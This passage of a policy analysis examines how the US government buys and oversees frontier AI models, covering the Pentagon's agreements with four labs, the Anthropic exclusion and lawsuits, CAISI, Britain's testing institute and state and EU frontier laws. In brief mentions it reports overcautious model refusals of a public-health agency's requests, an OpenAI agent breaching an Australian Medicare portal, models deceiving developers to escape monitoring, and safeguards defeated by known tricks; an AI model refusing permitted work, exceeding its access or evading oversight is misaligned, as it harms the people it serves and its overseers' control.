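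If the Pentagon chose a prototype's supplier competitively and the prototype succeeds, it can buy the production version from the same company without another competition. Winning a small prototype agreement can therefore be worth a great deal. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) enforces these conditions. In 2018 it upheld Oracle's protest against a cloud-computing award worth up to $950 million because the Army had not met the legal requirements for skipping competition. But GAO does not normally consider complaints that an agency chose the wrong winner of a prototype agreement, though it does for standard contracts.

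Congress also has poor information about what prototype spending leads to. The Pentagon's 2023 report to Congress listed 48 standard production contracts that had grown out of prototypes, but GAO found that only seven of them fit that description. Officials blamed a missing field in a data request.

### Fewer rules and fewer testers

Since 2025 the government has extended the exemptions. In March 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, made other transaction agreements the default for much of the department's software, and an executive order in April favored them for defense purchases generally. The annual defense act that President Trump signed in December 2025 then loosened the ordinary rules too:

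- It raised the contract value above which suppliers must provide certified cost data from $2.5 million to $10 million, for contracts made after 30 June 2026, as explained in Inside Government Contracts' *The $10 Million TINA Threshold Is Now in Effect* (2026).
- It gave nontraditional contractors sweeping relief from cost accounting and pricing rules, according to the National Law Review.
- It raised the values that trigger the Cost Accounting Standards for everyone else, as Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* notes.
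- It raised the approval limit for contracts awarded without competition from $10 million to $100 million, and exposed an existing supplier that files a baseless protest to losing up to 5% of what it earned while the protest delayed its replacement, according to Taft's *FY26 NDAA*.

Most of these changes concern price, so outsiders lose little from them. But fewer bid protests and competitions would mean less evidence about how suppliers' products compare. A protest is also one of the few occasions when a rival's lawyers examine an agency's reasoning.

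The cuts to the testing office matter more. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it reduced to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, saying that redundant functions slowed the delivery of weapons (Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025)). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorized civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by the following January. The letter from Senator Warren's office gives a higher starting figure of 126. The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 within a year.

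Staff told GAO that they now had too many programs, some in fields they did not know, and that weapons with undocumented faults were more likely to reach troops. They also feared that the military services would use fast-track programs to avoid testing. There are about 110 of those programs, and only 15 were on the office's list in February 2026. By the end of July, the office's unclassified annual reports were no longer on its website.

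By then, the scandals that led to the office's creation were more than forty years old. Congress still responded by requiring the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to carry out its duties, but legislators complained in an August 2026 letter to Hegseth that the Pentagon had not done so. A law passed at a time of public anger can remain in force for decades even as the government loses the staff who carry it out.

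### The 2025 agreements with four labs

In June 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed an agreement with OpenAI, and in July it signed others with Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each was worth up to $200 million. The office announced a "commercial-first approach" to AI (CDAO, 2025). All four are exempt prototype agreements. They will total $800 million only if the Pentagon uses every option, and *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (Breaking Defense, 2025) cautioned that this was not guaranteed.

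The public record shows only small commitments. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a database entry for OpenAI's agreement, lists $2.0 million committed by the end of March 2026, or 1% of the agreement's ceiling. HigherGov lists the same initial sum for Google's agreement. These entries may omit later money, particularly for classified work.

| Check | Did it apply? | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
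| Competition | Yes, on paper | The entries for OpenAI and Google describe open competition, and OpenAI's gives no number of bidders |
| Bid protest | Mostly not | GAO could review whether the Pentagon was allowed to use this form of agreement, but not normally its choice of labs |
| Certified cost data | Not automatically | Agreements of this kind fall outside the ordinary pricing rules |
| Contract audits | Very little | OpenAI's entry is marked exempt from Cost Accounting Standards, and the price is fixed |
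| Operational testing | Unclear | OpenAI agreed to test its own models, and a senator was still asking in March 2026 whether xAI's had been tested |
| Inspector general and GAO | Available | Both can investigate, and prototype agreements above $5 million normally give GAO access to records |
| False Claims Act | Yes | It covers requests for federal money under any form of agreement |
| Suspension and debarment | Available | The government can exclude a company for serious misconduct |

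The Pentagon had given up most of its usual ways of examining price, which is a modest loss at these sums, and there is little sign that outside testers examined the models closely instead. So the remaining checks were mainly ones that work after something has gone wrong.

Senator Warren's office (2025) questioned the competition for the contract, asking in September 2025 whether officials had discussed it with Elon Musk, xAI's owner, while he was working for the government. A second letter from Senator Warren's office (2026), sent in March, cited an NBC News report that a former defense employee had described xAI as a late addition. It also cited the Wall Street Journal, which reported that the National Security Agency had found security concerns with Grok, xAI's model, that did not apply to other models, and that the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI had resigned partly because safety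 had become an afterthought. Warren asked whether the Pentagon had done any of its usual testing on Grok. She is a political opponent of the administration, but an ordinary procurement would have left a fuller record for answering her questions.

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes 400 pages of documents that the publication sued to obtain. They show that the labs agreed to brief officials on their models, join simulated exercises and forecast the risks of coming systems. Ordinary suppliers seldom explain to the Pentagon how their future products might go wrong, so this could be a valuable kind of oversight. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that companies reporting on their own products have a conflict of interest, and that their forecasts have favored speculative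 dangers over demonstrated ones.

A February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's agreement, which covers classified networks, has a section headed "System Oversight". The government blacked out the whole section, so the public can't tell what checks it describes or whether anyone carries them out. The Intercept found no such section in the documents on Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for the papers on their classified work.

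A government buyer's own testing may be aimed at getting models that seldom refuse requests. The Pentagon released a version of its agreement with OpenAI that listed the "testing, evaluation, and refinement" of special models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI told The Intercept that the phrase came from a draft, that it had rejected the wording, and that the final agreement does not contain it. OpenAI's account implies that the Pentagon had asked for the wording.

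An army has good reason to want a model that will discuss weapons. But safety tests for the public check whether a model fails to refuse when it should, while a military customer may test for unnecessary refusals. Some of the limits on military use came from the sellers rather than the buyers. OpenAI said in 2025 that every use had to comply with its usage policies, and a disagreement over similar limits ended Anthropic's work with the Pentagon in early 2026.

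In the case of the misread car, the lab would have met its obligations if it had billed honestly and reported its test results accurately. The Pentagon might still demand a better model, because errors waste missiles and embarrass commanders. But the family's relatives could not use any of the checks in the table to force the Pentagon to do so, and would need a reporter, a legislator or an inspector general to take an interest.

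## When the government is both customer and overseer

The US government buys AI for the Pentagon, but it also writes the rules for AI companies, tests their models and can sue or restrict them. No bank or hospital has that combination of powers. A government has a double role toward a lab when it both relies on the lab's product and decides how strictly to oversee the lab.

Being both customer and overseer could make a government more lenient toward a lab or give it more leverage. Officials who need a product may avoid anything that might interrupt it, as the Defense Department did when it tried to protect AT&T, and as a federal security program did when it approved a Microsoft cloud that its own reviewers could not properly assess. But a lab that wants government business may also accept tests and conditions that no law requires.

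Buying from an AI lab can weaken or strengthen a government's oversight of it, depending on which side can more easily do without the other. Officials who have leverage can use it to demand a safer model or one with fewer restrictions. In early 2026 the Pentagon used its leverage against Anthropic, and the lawsuits that followed made private emails and internal memos public.

### The two limits Anthropic kept

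American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin recounted the relationship in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it one of four $200 million agreements. Military staff used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's terms for these users were looser than its public terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision.

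Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce these written limits.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, which covered autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

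Pentagon officials argued that the military should decide how to use what it buys, within the law, and that a supplier should have no veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said in a court declaration that Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call in real time whenever it wanted an exception to one of the limits. A commander in the middle of an operation could reasonably object to having to make that call.

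Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

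### The ultimatum and the ban

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract to buy AI. On 24 February he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable." Hegseth then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause.

Hegseth named two possible penalties. He could label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers whose products might let someone sabotage military systems, and shut it out of defense work. Or he could invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs. Lin later pointed out the contradiction in treating a company as both a national security threat and essential.

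Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for departments that relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred all military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", including work unrelated to the military. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies stopped using Claude within days.

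The written reasons came afterwards. In a four-page memo dated 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during combat. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic could afford to lose a $200 million agreement by then, but a ban on dealing with contractors threatened it far more. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it half or more of its revenue from defense-related customers, and several billion dollars in 2026. More than 100 business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. The government therefore had leverage even over a lab that hardly needed its money, because many of the lab's other customers needed government contracts. But Lin suspended the measures on 26 March,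 and Anthropic's revenue kept climbing.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Congress requires challenges under the newer one to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, and they ended in opposite results.

| | 2010 law (Section 3252) | 2018 supply-chain security law |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
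| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | 26 March: Lin suspends the measures | 8 April: the judges leave the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Why officials acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

By the time Lin ruled, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a secret way into Claude, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining objection was that it no longer trusted Anthropic, partly because of the company's statements to the press. Lin found that officials had retaliated against protected speech and punished the company without first giving it a hearing. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

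The D.C. Circuit gave national security more weight from the start. In April it refused to suspend Anthropic's supply-risk designation, contrasting the company's "relatively contained risk of financial harm" with the danger of judges managing military AI purchases during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer argued that an unhappy buyer can stop buying without damaging the seller's reputation (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

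In September the majority held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version and that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. He agreed that Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety is protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing the contract term.

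Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the law as covering deliberate and deceptive interference, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Because every lab trains its models to refuse some requests, the majority's reading could make any of them a supply-chain risk once the Pentagon objects to a refusal.

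On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work. Lin's ruling stops it from banning contractors' other dealings with Anthropic and protects the company's business with most of the civilian agencies that had acted on Trump's order.

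Pentagon officials gave units 180 days from early March to remove Claude, and the department has used the time to switch suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that almost all the classified work had moved. Replacing one frontier lab therefore took the Pentagon about seven months. That is far longer than the week or so a software firm might need, but short enough to make the threat of exclusion credible.

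### What the Pentagon was checking

Michael's memo raised some of the concerns a safety inspector would have, about hidden biases, models that change over time and tampering. But the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers already tested each new version of Claude before using it, without Anthropic's supervision, and Michael cited no test that Claude had failed. Hegseth mentioned no safety or security fault at the February meeting.

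The government's best example of a limit getting in the way of its work came from public health. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests, probably because questions about dangerous pathogens look similar whoever asks them. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An overcautious model can do harm, so a government's demand for fewer refusals is sometimes a legitimate complaint about quality.

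The two courts disagreed about why the government punished Anthropic, but on either account the dispute was over limits on how Claude could be used. Lin concluded that officials resented Anthropic's public defense of the limits, while Katsas concluded that they objected to its refusal to drop them. The Pentagon was therefore mostly pressing for fewer restrictions, not checking whether Claude was safe. Even if the Pentagon was right about who should decide on military uses, its pressure did nothing to make the model safer.

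The Pentagon kept xAI as a supplier despite reported security problems with Grok, which suggests that a company's willingness to accept the Pentagon's terms mattered more than its test results. This is more a suspicion than a finding, because the evidence covers only two companies and one administration, and the reports about xAI are unconfirmed.

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own classified agreement within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. The part OpenAI published lets the Pentagon use its models "for all lawful purposes", subject to operational requirements and existing safety and oversight protocols. OpenAI also claimed to have red lines of its own. It promised to supply the models only through the cloud, run its own safety software alongside them, and keep them off devices such as drones, where they might control weapons directly.

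A promise of lawful use protects people only from what the law prohibits. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026) that American agencies can legally buy large amounts of personal data from brokers. He argued that if AI then analyzes it all, the result could be mass surveillance that no law prohibits. Amodei wanted a separate ban for a similar reason.

OpenAI's deal also weakens the Pentagon's explanation for excluding Anthropic. Michael feared that a supplier could interfere with a model in use. Anthropic had no access to Claude once the military installed it, whereas OpenAI expected to update its filters while its model was running and to check for itself that nobody crossed its red lines. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon accepted more technical control from OpenAI than Anthropic ever had. One explanation is that the supplier's limits remain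 negotiable in practice under a filter, while a written ban is a public statement that the military may not do something. Outsiders can't check how much control OpenAI has because the agreement's oversight section is blacked out.

Hegseth's January instruction applied to every AI contract, so the eight companies that joined the Pentagon's classified networks in May presumably accepted the same clause.

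### How the dispute became public

The disagreement over the software license was unusually visible. Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that ChatGPT uninstalls rose nearly 300% in the days after OpenAI announced its deal. Former judges, retired military leaders, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

The uproar depended partly on consumers, who could delete ChatGPT and download Claude in protest because both companies sell to the public. People could not have protested this way against a model built only for government ministries. But the protest did not change the Pentagon's decision about Anthropic.

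Publicity also depended on Anthropic's willingness to refuse in public and then sue. The government disclosed the documents behind its formal determination only after that lawsuit began. The contracts stayed secret until The Intercept sued for them, more than a year after the companies had signed. A lab that quietly accepts the Pentagon's terms creates no court record, so the public is more likely to hear about failed negotiations than successful ones.

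Companies had reason to keep disagreements with the government quiet after February. Trade associations representing government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. Anthropic still wanted the government back as a customer. After its August court victory, it said it remained focused on working productively with the government on national security, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

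### The order of 2 June

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other parts of the government were trying to get Anthropic's newest model, Mythos Preview. The National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it in April. The government was treating Anthropic as both a threat and a partner, and officials needed some procedure for examining models this powerful.

Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary review, carried over from the version whose signing was canceled in May. Its stated purpose is to help protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. The order expressly rules out licensing, so a lab still does not need the government's approval to release a model.

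Cutting early access from 90 days to 30 limits what a review can achieve. Thirty days may be enough to run hacking tests and warn banks and power companies about weaknesses, but it is probably too short for a lab to retrain a model that fails badly, and the lab would have to agree to wait. The review's purpose is also narrow, so a model could pass every cybersecurity test and still misjudge insurance claims or help an agency watch its own citizens.

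The order also shifted influence within the government. Gizmodo, summarizing a Wall Street Journal report, describes it as a victory for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Some officials complained that it gave a new group work that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was already doing.

### CAISI stops publishing

CAISI is the US government's office for testing AI models. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It tests models by agreement with the labs and has no power to demand access. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in 2026. The labs agreed to supply versions with few or no safeguards, because testers need to know what a model can do once someone has got around its refusals.

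CAISI's duties include both looking for faults in American AI models and helping to defend their makers from foreign regulators. According to NIST, the standards agency that houses it, the center evaluates AI systems with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. It also represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

CAISI's position weakened quickly in 2026. In April the White House removed the agency's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision partly to hostility toward Anthropic, where Burns had worked. In May the Commerce Department deleted the details of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation. In June the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Cairncross was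 among the officials who gave the instruction, according to the Wall Street Journal.

Members of both parties objected. On 30 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser to let CAISI publish again, arguing that publication helps the United States compete (Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026)). In August Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to the Commerce Department about instability at the center and pointed out that the administration's own AI plan called for CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and publish the results where appropriate.

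CAISI has made some of its work public. NIST's site has its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. An earlier assessment of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, listed the nine public benchmarks the center had used and described a test of its own, in which models rewrote software in a different programming language, so a reader could dispute the choice of tests. But TRAINS, the task force through which CAISI and other agencies test for national security risks, had not disclosed which tests it planned to use on the American labs' models.

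### Strict but secret

Secret scrutiny can be severe. The directive of 12 June led Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline, an effect no review under the new order could have had. Anthropic says it did this without learning what the security concerns were.

Officials may have had a good reason for the restriction. But on 3 June, nine days earlier, Hegseth had refused to reconsider Anthropic's designation, and the two sides were still in court. Without a published reason, nobody outside the government could tell whether the restriction was a response to a dangerous model, part of the feud or both. Nor could anyone judge whether a more cooperative lab would have received the same order.

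When findings are public, people other than the regulator can act on them, as other employers did after OSHA's press releases. If a finding about one lab is classified, other labs can't learn from it. A bank choosing between two models, a state regulator, or a family suing over harm can't use it either. Independent researchers can't check whether the tests were any good. Legislators with clearances may see the result, but they can't easily cite it when arguing publicly for stricter rules.

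Keeping evidence of a model's faults secret does the most damage when the government is also the customer. Officials may overlook a fault in a model their colleagues rely on, and secrecy leaves the evidence with the people who had a reason to overlook it. They may also exaggerate a fault to punish a supplier, who may be unable to respond. Publishing the evidence guards against both problems.

The case for secrecy is strongest for hacking and biological weapons, where a detailed report of what a model can do could serve as instructions. Secrecy also protects the tests, because developers who know the questions can train models to answer them well without making the models any safer. Labs may hand over unreleased models more readily if the results stay private, which is important when the arrangement is voluntary. In classified tests, evaluators can also use intelligence about real attackers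 that they could never publish.

These are good reasons to withhold methods and technical details, but weaker reasons to hide which models the government tested, for how long, for what kinds of danger, and whether the lab fixed what the testers found. Publishing those facts would help an attacker very little. It could still embarrass a lab, and as long as testing is voluntary, some labs might respond by cooperating less.

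CAISI has shown that testers can work in private while the public still learns what was fixed. In 2025, it and Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and the companies then publicly described the resulting security improvements, as NIST reported. The weakness was that these accounts came from the companies themselves.

### Britain's mix of public and private testing

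The British institute began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It tests models before and after release, gives much of its feedback to the labs privately, and publishes research and some evaluations. It cannot block a release. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart published joint reports on a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. They disclosed in the Claude report that publicly known tricks had defeated most of the safeguards tested, a finding Anthropic might have preferred to keep private.

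The UK government has both roles too. The institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 to explore using their models in public services. The same minister therefore had reasons to want the government to use the models and to want their faults found. Publishing some results helps outsiders watch for a conflict between these aims.

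Labs give the institute access voluntarily, so it may hesitate to publish a finding that would make one of them withdraw, and outsiders would not know what it had left out. A law giving the institute a right of access would let it publish unwelcome results without risking its next test.

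## Which AI rules depend on who the customer is

Britain's testers need the labs' consent, but labs also have legal duties they can't decline. Whether a company has one of these duties depends on a legal trigger, such as the computing power used to train a model, the developer's revenue, the number of users or what people use the product for.

Some ways of deciding which companies a law covers would weaken oversight of business AI even if the public stayed interested. The EU's Digital Markets Act reached cloud services three years after online shops, partly because its thresholds depend on the number of users. If AI laws worked the same way, a lab could escape some legal duties by selling to banks instead of individuals.

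The main laws on frontier models apply regardless of who buys them. This weakens the fourth premise, that nothing replaces public pressure. But these laws mainly cover the most serious dangers, and the rules on everyday harm depend much more on who the customer is.

| Rule | Legal trigger | Main duty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, from January 2026 | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for developers above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents within 15 days | Attorney general |
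| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | Much the same, with 72 hours to report incidents | Attorney general and a new state office |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | The same | Much the same, with 72 hours to report incidents and yearly independent audits from 2028 | Attorney general, with the state emergency agency |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models, from August 2025 | A model that can do a wide range of tasks, with stricter duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Document the model and, for the most capable ones, test it and reduce serious risks | European Commission's AI Office |
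| California's SB 243, from January 2026 | A chatbot that can meet a user's social needs | Disclose that it is AI, have a plan for users at risk of suicide, and protect minors | Users, who can sue |
| Federal consumer protection law | An unfair or deceptive business practice | Don't mislead customers or injure them unfairly | Federal Trade Commission |

### The state frontier laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, California's AI safety law, on 29 September 2025 (California Governor's Office, 2025). New York followed that December. Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

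The three laws share most of their wording, so one definition determines whether business sales count. Under AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in a research database, a lab deploys a model when it makes it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software." Both a bank that pays for API access and a defense ministry are third parties. When a lab deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report on the model's intended uses and restrictions, even if the lab has no consumer customers. A large developer must also include summaries of its risk assessments.

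The bank has no duties under these laws. Companies that only use, host or build on another developer's model are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

The revenue trigger counts money from any customer, so growth in business sales can bring a lab under stricter rules. Anthropic's revenue was below the $500 million threshold in 2024 but about nine times the threshold in 2025. A lab whose only revenue was a $200 million Pentagon agreement would remain a small developer with lighter duties, unless it belonged to a larger corporate group.

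The laws also cover models that a lab uses only internally. A large developer must describe in its framework how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's controls. It must also send the state a summary of its risk assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The summary isn't public, and the developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report unless it deploys the model.

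Almost all of these duties concern "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping human control. An insurer's model that wrongly refuses thousands of claims could hurt far more than 50 people without meeting this definition.

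The definition of a reportable incident is narrower still. Three of its four categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that shows a much higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI would probably not have had to report its agent's breach of an Australian Medicare portal under these laws, unless the agent had also deceived OpenAI in that way. While debating California's law, legislators limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

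A trigger based on computing power has a weakness unrelated to who the customer is. A lab can train a small model to imitate a large one with far fewer operations than the large one needed, and businesses often want small models because they are cheap. If training keeps getting more efficient while the threshold stays at 10²⁶ operations, dangerous models could fall below it. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

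### The EU AI Act

The EU's duties apply to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, and the Act's preamble lists API access as one way of doing so. Providers must document the model, publish a summary of its training data and give technical information to companies that build on it. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

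The European Commission can also put a model below that line in the stricter group. One criterion is the model's reach, and the Act presumes a high impact once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The number of individual users is also a criterion, but the Act gives no figure for it. A lab with many business users could therefore face stricter duties even if it were little known to the public.

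Article 2 excludes AI systems that companies supply, or governments use, exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A lab that sells one model to both hospitals and armies keeps its duties for that model. The most natural reading is that a model trained only for an army would be exempt, but this is less clear because the exclusion covers "systems" and the duties described above apply to "models".

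The EU rules on internal use are weaker than the American ones. According to the EU preamble, the duties for AI models don't apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A lab that used an unreleased model only for its own research could be exempt.

The Act has a separate list of high-risk uses, which carry duties for the companies that build and use such systems. The list includes scoring a person's credit and pricing life and health insurance. It does not include a private insurer's decision to refuse a claim, so an insurer's claims model could fall outside the list even though a bank's credit model is covered.

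### Rules written for consumers

Chatbot laws depend on the customer because they apply only to certain kinds of product. SB 243 was one of more than a dozen AI laws that California enacted in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). SB 243 covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations. It excludes bots that companies use only for customer service, business operations or internal research. A similar New York law has been in force since November 2025.

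SB 243 requires a company to tell users that they are talking to a machine if they might reasonably think otherwise. The company must also have a plan for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and, at least every three hours, remind users it knows are minors to take a break. Users injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, whereas only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties under the state frontier laws.

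Legislators could use both kinds of trigger in one law. An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would have required safety plans from both frontier developers and large chatbot providers. The law Illinois enacted in July covers only frontier developers.

General consumer protection law is broader, but how much it protects a buyer depends largely on who the buyer is. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices that affect commerce, and the commission has often used it to protect small businesses as well as individuals. A practice is unfair only if it causes consumers substantial injury, they could not reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. A large bank that signs a negotiated contract is expected to protect its own interests. In *Linear Technology v.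 Applied Materials* (2007), a California appeals court held that a corporation can't sue under the state's unfair competition law over contracts that involve neither the general public nor individual consumers.

The commission has also tried to hold an AI supplier responsible for what its customers might do. In 2024 it accused Rytr, a company that sold an AI writing tool, of giving subscribers the means to produce fake reviews. It set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025, after the Trump administration told it to review cases that might burden AI innovation. The commission has now backed away from a theory that could have made a lab answerable for deception by its business customers.

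So patients whose claims are reviewed by an insurer's AI model have to rely on rules that apply to the insurer. A California law in force since January 2025 requires a doctor or other qualified health professional, rather than software alone, to decide whether treatment is medically necessary. The law protects some patients well, but it places the duty on the health plan rather than the model's supplier. If the same model made the same mistake for 40 insurers, regulators would have to find the mistake at each one, or notice the pattern and trace it to the supplier.

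### One model, three customers

Suppose a lab with $2 billion in yearly revenue trains a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It sells the model first as a public chatbot, then through an API to banks, and finally to a defense ministry for classified work.

| Rule | Public chatbot | API for banks | Classified defense work |
|---|---|---|---|
| State frontier laws | Full duties | Full duties | Framework stays, but secrecy can hide the details, and California gives way to conflicting federal contracts |
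| EU AI Act, model duties | Full duties | Full duties, including technical information for companies that build on the model | None if the model is exclusively military, full duties if civilians also use it |
| Companion-chatbot laws | Probably apply | Don't apply to bots used only for business operations | Don't apply |
| Consumer protection law | Applies | Applies to deception, but with fewer people who can complain | Little practical effect |

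The rules on minors, suicidal users and disclosure cover the chatbot but not the bank API. The gap matters less for fraud detection, where the rules would have little to protect. But if the bank uses the model in its own customer service chat, vulnerable customers could tell it about their debts and despair, and the chatbot law would exclude it as long as it did only customer service.

After this change, the lab still has all its frontier duties, including publishing its framework and assessing whether the model could help someone make a weapon. The banks may also take on duties. New York's financial regulator has told banks and insurers that the launch of a powerful new model can be a reason to update their risk assessments, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*.

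The move to classified work changes the rules more. All three state laws exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from catastrophic risk, so a lab selling to the Pentagon doesn't have to assess the dangers of lawful military operations. This exclusion is sensible, since states can't regulate how the country fights, and a weapon may be meant to kill more than 50 people. But a state regulator would have trouble finding out whether a secret operation was lawful.

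If the lab retrains the model to refuse fewer military requests, the new version may count as a substantial modification that needs its own transparency report. The lab could leave out details on national security grounds, as long as it described the kind of omission and the reason where possible. California's SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so a clause forbidding the lab to publish anything about the military version could cancel its duty to report on it. The federal government, as a customer, can therefore negotiate away part of a state's oversight. New York's law has no such exception, and neither did the Illinois bill.

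These American exclusions apply only to American government activity. If the customer were Britain's Ministry of Defence, neither the exclusion for lawful federal activity nor the contract clause would apply, though the lab could still withhold trade secrets. The EU exclusion covers military work for any country, so a lab could have duties under California's AI rules but not the EU's for the same classified model.

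### Who would notice a violation

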